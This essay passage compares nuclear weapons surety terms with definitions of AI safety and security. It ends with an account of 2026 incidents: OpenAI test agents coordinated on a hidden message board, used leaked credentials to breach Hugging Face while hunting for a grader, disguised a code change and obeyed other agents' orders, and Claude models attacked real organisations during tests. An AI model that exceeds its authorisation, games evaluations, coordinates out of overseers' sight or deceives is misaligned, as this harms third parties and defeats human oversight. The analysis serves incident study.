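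Such compromises are deliberate. Stevens reports a principle that he calls "no premium for 'safer'", under which two designs that both meet the agreed limit on risk are compared only on cost, size and weight, even if one is safer. The Sandia fact sheet *The Safety and Security of Nuclear Weapons*, however, describes the stockpile as safe and secure but says that limits on mass and volume kept designers from applying their safety and security principles perfectly.

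### Guards, pairs and codes

The first aim of nuclear weapons security is to keep unauthorised people away from the weapons. If that fails, guards must do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately. The Department of Defense's handbook divides this into deterring attackers, detecting them, delaying them, denying them access and defeating them.

Guards are less effective against people who are allowed inside, so the services screen everyone who works with the weapons and apply the two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This helps prevent both treachery and ordinary mistakes. The Department of Defense's directive also bars people with access to secret information about ways to bypass a weapon's protections from any two-person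 team that could give them access to a weapon.

Use control applies when an unauthorized person may already have the weapon. Stevens defines it as the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation after physical security had failed. The best-known device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Some weapons also have a system that lets their crew disable them without an explosion, or one that wrecks important parts when it senses tampering.

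Other codes apply to the aircraft, missile or submarine that carries the weapon. Missile, submarine and bomber crews all need a code from outside before they can launch or release their weapons. A strong link and a permissive action link both require the right signal, but the strong link protects against an accident that sends electricity to the wrong place, while the permissive action link is meant to stop a person who is trying to get past it.

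Like the always/never rule, the official definition of use control has two requirements, that measures allow authorised use and that they "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. The word "delay" suggests that designers expect a skilled thief to make progress against a lock, given enough time. The lock therefore gives the guards time to recover the weapon.

### One in a billion

The numerical limits in the Department of Defense's manual concern nuclear detonations that happen too early because a component malfunctions:

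| Situation | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, before launch or the pre-arming signal | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal conditions, before launch or the pre-arming signal | 1 in 1,000,000 per accident or exposure |
| A missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| A bomb after the pre-arming signal, endangering the aircraft that carries it | 1 in 1,000 |

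The limits are much looser once a crew is using the weapon, because an authorised person has already given some of the signals that the safety devices require, leaving fewer barriers.

The limit for normal conditions applies to one weapon, but the country has thousands. The US government declared a stockpile of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. If every one of them only just met the limit, the chance of at least one such detonation over all their lifetimes would be no more than:

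3,748 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000037, or about 1 in 270,000

This upper limit holds even if the failures are not independent, because the sum of the separate chances is never less than the chance that at least one happens. The limit covers decades of storage and handling, so the risk in any one year is smaller.

The permitted risk for each accident is up to one in a million, so the total for four bad accidents would be slightly higher than for the entire stockpile over its lifetime in normal conditions. That is a good reason for the rule against deliberately exposing weapons to abnormal conditions except in an emergency.

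Nobody can check a probability of one in a billion by counting explosions, because there have never been nearly enough weapons. Engineers have to argue from the design, for example by multiplying the small chances that separate devices fail. This assumes that the devices fail independently, so the result could be badly wrong if a fire damaged both strong links. Stevens writes that the risks can never be zero or truly known. The requirements have also changed over time. For the earliest weapons with sealed cores, they ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000.

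The table contains no figure for theft, sabotage or deliberate misuse. These risks are as hard to estimate for weapons as for power stations, and for unauthorised use, according to Stevens, analysts work through threat scenarios instead. Putting safety and security under one name does not make the risks easier to estimate. Knowing that a weapon meets its one-in-a-billion limit would not help a reader judge whether a guard might steal it.

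### Where the categories overlap

The weapons programme's official definitions do not neatly assign accidents to safety, thieves to security and disobedient officers to control.

The Department of Defense's manual lists the "accidental or unauthorized" launch of a weapon by US or allied forces among the possible results of a "nuclear weapon accident", if the launch could create a risk of war. It defines "nuclear weapon incident" to cover both accidents and intentional hostile events, and "safety-related" to cover things that could reduce a weapon's safety "either deliberately or inadvertently". The department's handbook likewise describes safety as measures against detonations caused by accidents, errors, acts of nature and unauthorised actions.

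Security also overlaps with control. The manual defines security as protection against "loss of control, theft, or diversion" of a weapon, among other things. The Department of Defense's directive uses "loss of custody" instead of "loss of control". Custody means responsibility for a weapon's movement and for access to it, so "loss of control" here does not refer to AI systems escaping human direction.

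Sources also classify individual measures differently, and some measures fall into more than one category. The handbook puts the two-person rule under security, while the manual lists it among the safety rules. The U.S. Air Force discusses the rule under both safety and reliability. It also treats permissive action links as a safety measure, while the handbook puts them under use control. The handbook says the sensor that follows a weapon's path provides both safety and control.

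The definitions overlap partly because American officials often use "safety" to mean preventing any unwanted nuclear explosion, whatever the cause. The IAEA's joint glossary treats harmful radiation in a similar way. Overlapping definitions are untidy, but they do less harm than gaps would, because a precaution that both the safety and security rules require, such as having two people in the room, is still taken.

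The directive also requires officials to consider how any decision about safety, security or control affects the other two. This may be the most useful thing that surety adds in practice. It stops a security office from treating a safety problem as another office's responsibility, though it doesn't set which of the three takes priority when they conflict.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and meant to move them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without their nuclear warheads, but six still had them. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require and flew to Barksdale the next day. Airmen there discovered the warheads that evening, about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage.

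The Air Force and a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, both examined what had gone wrong. Several crews in turn had failed to make checks that would have revealed the warheads. A member of the flight crew inspected the missiles under only one wing, and those had no warheads. The task force also described a long decline in the military's attention to nuclear work.

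Nobody meant to move the warheads, and no thief or saboteur was involved, so judged by its cause this accident looks like a safety failure. The devices that prevent an accidental nuclear explosion did not fail, however, and if the bomber had crashed, the strong and weak links would still have been there to protect the warheads. The danger increased because the crew did not know what they were carrying. In an emergency, they could not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons or warned rescuers about the plutonium.

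The case for calling it a security failure is stronger. The Department of Defense's manual dates from 2014, but its definition of security fits the events well. The Air Force still physically had the warheads, but for a day and a half the people responsible for them did not know where they were. The proper guards were missing because nobody knew there was anything nuclear to guard. A thief who had learned of the mistake would have found the warheads much easier to steal than usual.

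Whether it was also a failure of control depends on the meaning of "control". Use control did not fail, because nobody tried to arm the missiles and a bomber crew cannot do so without an authorisation code from outside. But the Department of Defense's handbook also requires weapons to be under "positive control" at all times, and these warheads were not, because everyone believed they were in a bunker in another state. The mistake also affected the "always" half of the always/never rule, because if the president had ordered an attack that night, six of the weapons that commanders expected to find in storage at Minot would have been missing.

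The most accurate short description of the incident is a security failure with an accidental cause. The manual's present rules would divide it differently, because they put the requirements for receipts when weapons change hands and for two knowledgeable people to be present under safety. An investigator who looked only for hostile acts, or only for technical faults in the warheads, would have found nothing.

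## How AI researchers and the EU code define the two words

In 2016 an influential group of AI researchers used "safety" to refer to preventing accidents, much as nuclear engineers do. By 2025 an international report on "AI safety" also covered fraud and the making of biological weapons. Other researchers have tried to separate safety from security again. The European Union uses both words in a code that helps companies comply with a binding law.

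### From accidents to an umbrella term

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. They remarked that the work of preventing such accidents was often called "AI safety" in public discussions. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and they sorted its possible accidents by what went wrong in the design.

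A cleaning robot can cause harm even when nobody attacks it. The designer may have given it the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. Sometimes the goal is right but impractical to check every time. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object. The robot may also do damage while it is learning, by trying a wet mop on an electrical socket, or later, by applying what it learned in an office to a factory floor.

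Amodei and colleagues put attacks under two other headings. "Security" meant attacks on a legitimate AI system, as when a criminal fools a face-recognition program. "Abuse" meant attacks that use an AI system, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website. The use of "abuse" as a separate term for misuse has since largely disappeared.

Researchers concerned with the distant future had used "safety" for longer. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), this usage became prominent in the mid-2000s and meant protecting humanity from very powerful systems that might behave harmfully. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied such systems. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative and preferred problems that researchers could test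 on existing software. But both groups worried mainly about what the system itself might do, with no criminal involved.

The term soon widened. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts that Dan Hendrycks and others included monitoring and "systemic safety" in a 2022 survey of the field. Systemic safety concerns the wider setting in which a system runs, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The same work says ordinary software safety methods are not enough for AI because an AI model learns its own rules instead of following rules written by programmers. The model stores these rules in weights that people can't readily interpret, so an engineer can't find a fault by reading through them.

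The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned a scientific review of AI risks. Its first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), opened its chapter on risks with malicious use. The glossary of the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines a system's safety as the property of "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". It defines security as the property of "being resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

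These definitions depend on the direction of harm, so they include misuse under safety. The glossary also connects safety with security by giving poor cybersecurity as an example of a "risk factor", because poor cybersecurity makes it easier for malicious people to obtain and misuse a system.

The report has "safety" in its title but also covers risks outside its own definition of the word. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and the last group includes lost jobs and weakened critical thinking. A program that replaces a clerk may be working as its makers intended, with nobody misusing it. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the first edition also counted environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement as systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the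 most advanced systems.

### Average cases and worst cases

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, also distinguish the two words by the direction of harm, and consider this compatible with the definitions the UK institute used at the time. They care more about making sure both aims get attention than about settling the definitions. They worry that academics may ask for "AI safety" rules with attackers in mind, and that officials used to separating the two words may then write rules that cover only accidents.

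Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to ensure they also considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on device cybersecurity in 2022. In AI research, a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excludes "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded such research.

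Qi and colleagues also searched the technical report on Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five uses of "security" concerned attacks on the model. This is weak evidence that Meta neglected such attacks, because a company can discuss them as a safety issue.

The difference in method is easier to demonstrate. Safety researchers usually try to reduce the average harm over the situations they expect, while security researchers try to reduce the greatest harm that an opponent could cause. In simplified symbols:

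Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x) over x drawn from D

Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over x in A

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a request, and L for the resulting harm. D is the mix of requests ordinary users send, and A is the set of all requests an attacker could send. As with the backup pumps at a nuclear plant, an attacker can cause a failure at will, even one too rare to affect the average.

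Suppose that a chatbot refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. (The figures are invented.) As an average this looks good. But if each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The British testers who sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts about anthrax started from the same assumption as security researchers, although their employer was then better known for "safety".

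This difference helps to explain a dispute over "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Critics of the research point out that the bomb-making instructions researchers extract this way are often naive and impractical, so little harm follows. Qi and colleagues answer that the system is supposed to maintain the restriction, so breaking it is a security failure even if the instructions are useless. They expect the practice to prove useful as models become more capable and their answers more dangerous. Conversely, a filter that a determined attacker can get around may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm to ordinary users, so a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the filter is worthless.

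They acknowledge a grey area in their division between hostile and ordinary use. Some people send a chatbot provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun, as users did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. These users are not quite attackers, but a developer who planned only for sincere questions would be unprepared for them.

### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", and security as its resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations".

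Alice sends Bob a message and adds a checksum, a short number that she works out from the message by a publicly known rule. Real networks use a cyclic redundancy check, but adding up the digits shows the idea. If the message is "pay 250", the checksum is 2 + 5 + 0 = 7. Suppose noise on the line turns the 2 into a 9. Bob receives "pay 950" with the checksum 7, adds up the digits and gets 14. The numbers don't match, so he knows that the message has changed.

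Eve, who wants to cheat Bob, can make the same change on purpose. She knows the rule too, so she replaces the 7 with a 14, and Bob finds nothing wrong when he checks. A more complicated public rule would not help, because Eve could also follow it.

Alice and Bob can stop Eve by sharing a secret key. Alice attaches a "message authentication code", S = MAC(m, k), instead of a checksum. The code depends on both the message m and the key k. Bob recalculates it from the message he received and his copy of the key. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce the matching code without the key.

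The keyed code would also catch the random error, so the security tool in this example also provides safety. AI developers can't count on their security measures to do the same. Lin and colleagues point out that intensive training to resist attacks may make a model less accurate or less fair when it answers ordinary requests.

Alice may type "pay 950" by mistake, and the message will then pass both the checksum and the keyed code. Many of the accidents that Amodei and colleagues describe are similar in that the system carries out a goal that its designer got wrong. Alice may also want to cheat Bob herself. The key doesn't protect him then, because she has it. A model that deceives its developer is more like Alice than Eve, because it is already inside the system with whatever access the developer gave it. Lin and colleagues count misaligned aims as a safety problem because no outside attacker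 is involved, but the methods they recommend for ordinary faults assume that the system isn't trying to hide them.

### Where misuse belongs

If intent separates safety from security, misuse should be a security matter, and Lin and colleagues do treat an attacker who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem. In their summary of chatbot risks, however, safety includes preventing the model from giving inherently harmful instructions, while security includes stopping attackers who get past its filters. When a user who means harm gets help with a pathogen just by asking, the user's intent points to security, but the fault is that the model answered, which points to safety. Lin and colleagues also use "misuse" for an honest user who relies on a chatbot's mistaken medical advice, so the word doesn't always imply a bad motive in their paper.

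In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), Chang, Saade and colleagues at Cisco, which sells networking and security products, deliberately classify misuse under both AI security and AI safety. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and damage to integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values.

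Their framework lists 19 goals that an attacker might have, 40 techniques for reaching them, and a safety list of 25 kinds of harmful content. Weapons information is on the safety list and also under one of the attacker's goals, because someone may use a security attack to obtain it. Listing it twice is reasonable, since one company may block the attack and another may filter the answer. But the whole safety list appears under that goal, including unauthorised medical advice and the false statements that language models produce by accident. Read literally, the framework counts a drug dose that a chatbot invents as an attacker's goal, even when nobody is attacking the chatbot.

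None of the 19 goals describes a model that deceives its developer without an attacker's involvement. The definitions cover such a model, under "alignment with human values" on the safety side and perhaps under "accountability" on the security side, but a company that planned its tests using only the list of threats would probably miss this kind of deception. Buyers should treat the comparison with rival frameworks as a vendor's opinion, because Chang and colleagues rate their own framework as complete on all seven points and give no rival a full mark on more than one.

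### The EU's Safety and Security chapter

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to help companies meet these duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

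"Systemic risk" also has two meanings. In the Act, it refers to risks that are specific to the most powerful general-purpose models and have large effects. Bengio and colleagues say they use it differently, for risks that arise from the way AI changes society, such as job losses.

Companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
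- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. The code sorts countermeasures, not risks, into safety and security, so a company worried about biological weapons needs measures of both kinds.

Safety mitigations change how a model behaves or who can use it. A company may remove dangerous material from the training data, check what users ask and what the model answers, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It may also limit access to vetted users at first. These measures must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks. The code's "safety" therefore includes protection against deliberate attackers, the worst case that security researchers consider.

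Security mitigations protect the model against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The company has to state which attackers it is preparing for, including outsiders and its own staff, and protect the weights and the computers that hold them. This list of attackers is close to the design basis threat at a nuclear power station, except that a government writes the nuclear one.

The code's section on insiders covers models as well as employees. Under it, companies should guard against models that try to copy their own weights elsewhere or sabotage the work. Security staff therefore have to treat a misaligned model as a possible security threat, even when no person has hostile intentions.

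The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. It also ends if the company publishes the model's weights, since nobody then needs to steal them. The safety commitment still applies after publication, but it becomes harder to meet. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers can't recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its restrictions more easily.

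Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must still meet the Act's requirements. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and providing adequate "cybersecurity protection", the narrowest of the three senses of AI security. The requirements took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, examine a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has signed the code may use it to show that it complies, while one that hasn't must show this in another adequate way. In the summer of 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security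 chapter.

### Five cases

The table applies each definition to five cases. Its authors do not discuss every case, so some entries are inferences from their wording.

| Definition | A model deceives its developer | A user seeks help with a pathogen | A thief steals the weights | Somebody poisons the training data | A model gives wrong medical advice in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Safety | Neither ("abuse") | Security | Security | Safety |
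| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Safety | Safety | Security | Security | Safety |
| Qi and colleagues | Safety | Both | Security | Security | Safety |
| Lin and colleagues | Safety | Security, partly safety | Security | Security | Safety |
| Chang and colleagues | Safety, but not on the list of threats | Both | Security | Security | Safety, but also under an attacker's goal |
| EU code | Safety, and security if it tries to escape | Safety | Security | Mostly security | Usually outside the chapter |

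The definitions match on theft and nearly match on poisoned data, where somebody tampers with the examples a model learns from. They differ most on the pathogen case, because the user means harm but the model answers a question, as it was built to do. Qi and colleagues would call getting past a restriction a security failure and any harm to people afterwards a safety failure.

Medical advice is the other exception. The EU chapter concerns large-scale harm, so it does not cover a single wrong answer. A company would have to consider bad advice only if it might become a risk to public health across society.

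### Who has to act

The label on the pathogen case affects who is responsible. Treating it as a safety matter means the developer has to build a model that won't help, while treating it as a security matter shifts attention to the user, and so to the police and intelligence services. American liability law may encourage this shift. Qi and colleagues suggest that a company with no restrictions could be liable for harm that follows, but that if it had followed best practice and a user got past its restrictions, a court might find that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They add that nobody has settled what counts as best practice against such attacks, which makes it even harder to hold a company responsible.

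This argument is harder to make under the EU code, which makes the developer responsible for ensuring that a model's refusals withstand attack, whatever the user intended. A government still needs other ways to deal with the user, who can switch to a different model.

A developer's security staff must prevent the theft of model weights, because its safety staff may be able to do little afterwards. The thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, so a single theft could remove most of the benefit of even excellent safety work.

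Under all six definitions, the deceptive model is a safety problem, so a company would normally give it to researchers who study misalignment. But an average from tests is useful only if the model behaves the same way in deployment, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment. The researchers therefore need to assume, as security staff do, that they face an opponent that adapts, and security staff need to know that this opponent may be a model their own company made.

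Poisoned data is harder to classify as a safety or security problem, because nobody may notice the attack until the model starts making mistakes. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model begins to misread X-rays. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure if flaws in the images had confused the model, and a security failure if an attacker had poisoned its training data. The doctors would see the same wrong diagnoses either way, and would have to stop relying on the model before anyone knew the cause, much as the staff of a nuclear plant start the generators without asking who cut the power. Finding no intruder would not show that the model is fit to use, so the developer would need people who can look for accidental faults as well as attacks.

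## The 2026 breaches by AI agents, sorted by the nuclear terms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and works through a task in many steps, choosing each step itself. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack another company, but to Hugging Face the break-in looked like the work of skilled hackers. The case is therefore hard to classify as either an accident or an attack.

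### From a test to another company's servers

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the agent got in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, the agents ran in sandboxes, sealed-off computers without internet access. The company had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models run with, to see what the models could do at full strength.

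The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. An agent given one of these targets and a large computing budget kept looking for another way to pass.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days to work out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that an agent noticed on 8 July that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared software store. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

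Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained the answer. They searched for information about the grader, first on the internet and then inside Hugging Face, using login details that its users had left exposed. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copying four private collections of its code.

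The agents were trying to beat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test verified only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to the agents four days later, after an alarm on its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already cancelled two of the logins.

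These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions the outside investigators could look into, and it could remove non-public information from their report. It did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues found a number of errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

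### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

The models had to find a flag in a fictional company's network, using any method. They were told that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

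In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional one. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour, including one belonging to a security company that Claude had never heard of. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

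Anthropic considers these cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Anthropic's description is a fair account of how the trouble started, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because by the end that model no longer had a false belief to excuse it. Mythos 5 is a harder case. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that nothing around it was real. Anthropic thinks the model went too far regardless of what it believed.

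### What people called it

Before anyone knew where the agents came from, Hugging Face used the ordinary language of computer crime. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) uses the words "intrusion", "attacker" and "adversary", and mentions a report to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the incident a breach and a cyberattack.

OpenAI started with the same vocabulary. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", and filed the page under "Security". In a quote at the bottom of that page, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, draws a lesson about "AI safety" instead.

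By late August the company was describing the incident in terms of alignment as well as security. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned", says no human directed them, and describes the incident as a "warning shot" about loss of control. The technical report published the same day has one chapter on lessons for security and another on lessons for alignment. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

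The outside investigators used the terms "hack" and "attack", but also "misalignment incident". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used both "cyberattack" and "rogue AI incident". *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the case an autonomous AI attack and notes that no human directed it. The programmer Simon Willison came closest to combining the nuclear categories with the phrase "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

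Some press coverage blurred the difference between the two companies' cases. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that Claude "broke out" of its test environment, although Anthropic says the models went through an open path and never deliberately tried to escape. Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reserved the word "rogue" for OpenAI's models.

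The OECD incident monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) uses both main terms, "safety" and "security", in its headline. The entry attributes the breach to a "malfunction", which suggests a broken part. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

None of these labels is wrong, but most of them answer only one of the questions that a nuclear investigator would want to separate.

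### Was it an accident?

By the nuclear standard, the attack was an accident on OpenAI's part, because nobody at the company intended it. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment and had nothing to gain from attacking a company whose services it used.

An accident can still be somebody's fault. The agents had been leaving notes for one another on a message board since May, and late that month one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared software store. The security team found that agents had administrator access, repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board. Axios'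 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This is hard to accept, because each of these was common. Before the attack, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and the agents had been writing to one another for two months. The company could have planned for an accident that combined all three, and a nuclear regulator would want to know why the design basis had left it out.

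The agents' part in the Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. They searched for a way in, shared it and divided up the work. The IAEA's 2022 definition of security covers "intentional unauthorized acts", and the attack fits that definition if an agent's planning counts as intention.

The evidence for what an agent "wanted" or "knew" is its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. The notes show planning beyond reasonable doubt. Writing a nuclear glossary never required deciding whether planning of this kind amounts to intention, and people who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about that.

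### Was there a hostile actor?

No person wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the breach, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But many agents had noted that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task. One declined to join in because it considered the others' uploads malicious. Another used stolen login details to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change in a way that made it look harmless. Wijk and colleagues call this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive".

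Carreira judged hostility by motive, and the investigators judged it by conduct. Conduct matters more to the defenders. The agents adapted as a human intruder would, finding another route when OpenAI closed one, and Hugging Face's staff had to close the holes and replace the stolen credentials whatever the motive was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises security teams that the operator was new, but its moves were familiar, and so are the defences.

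The agents were also insiders. OpenAI had given them a working login for the shared software store, and they used it to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons depends on the second person being ready to object, and the agents seldom were. Among about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because this would be unauthorised, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

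There were exceptions. Some agents left the board, and when one agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to private data, another vetoed the plan and the first dropped it. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. A second copy of a model is a poor choice for the second person in a two-person rule, because it is likely to make the same mistake as the first copy.

### Did the agents do their task?

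They did not. Their instructions were to break into one target through one named flaw, with a warning that any other method would count as a failure.

Their actual aim is less certain. In July, OpenAI said the models had gone after test solutions and were "hyperfocused" on passing. A month later, the outside investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the grader worked. They used an AI system to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by main motive. It classified about 60 as seeking to learn about the grader and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The two motives are often hard to tell apart, and an AI system did the classifying, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

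Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and instead volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. One agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

If the agents had merely been too keen to pass, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by removing the impossible tasks. That would not be enough if agents pick up goals from one another. OpenAI now counts this among four patterns of misalignment behind the attack, along with cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, and unauthorised communication.

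Anthropic's models followed their instructions much more closely. They had to capture a flag by any means, they had no list of forbidden places, and their instructions were wrong about the internet. If reliability means doing the assigned job, the models were fairly reliable, and that reliability harmed three organisations.

### Who had authorised it?

Nobody had authorised the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed its agents to attack the test targets, but had no right to let them enter anyone else's servers. Agents often noted this limit themselves. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

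The only complication is that some agents treated other agents' messages as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work together in certain settings, and one of its researchers suggested that this might explain why they followed instructions from unfamiliar agents. The investigators could not pursue this because it fell outside the questions they had agreed with OpenAI.

On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity on the board, agents began to sign their orders cryptographically. Like the keyed code that Alice sends to Bob, a signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender had the right to give the order. The attack would have been unauthorised even if every signature on the board had been genuine. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

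The same four questions give different results for the two companies:

| Question | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an accident? | Yes for the company, after missed warnings; the agents planned it | Yes for the company; one model carried on after recognising a real target |
| Was there a hostile actor? | No hostile person; the agents behaved like attackers | No hostile person; the models thought for most of the time that they were in an exercise |
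| Did the system do its task? | No | Largely, but against the wrong targets |
| Was the action authorised? | No, and agents often noted this | Not by the victims; the instructions set no limits |

The Hugging Face case was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. Sorting by the direction of harm gives the same result at first, because OpenAI's system had harmed another company. When the agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, the case became a security matter for OpenAI too. Everybody agrees only on the question of authorisation, which neither "safety" nor "security" refers to directly.

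### "Surety" in writing about AI

In the nuclear weapons programme, the term "surety" does include authorisation. People rarely apply it to AI, and most who have done so work at Sandia.

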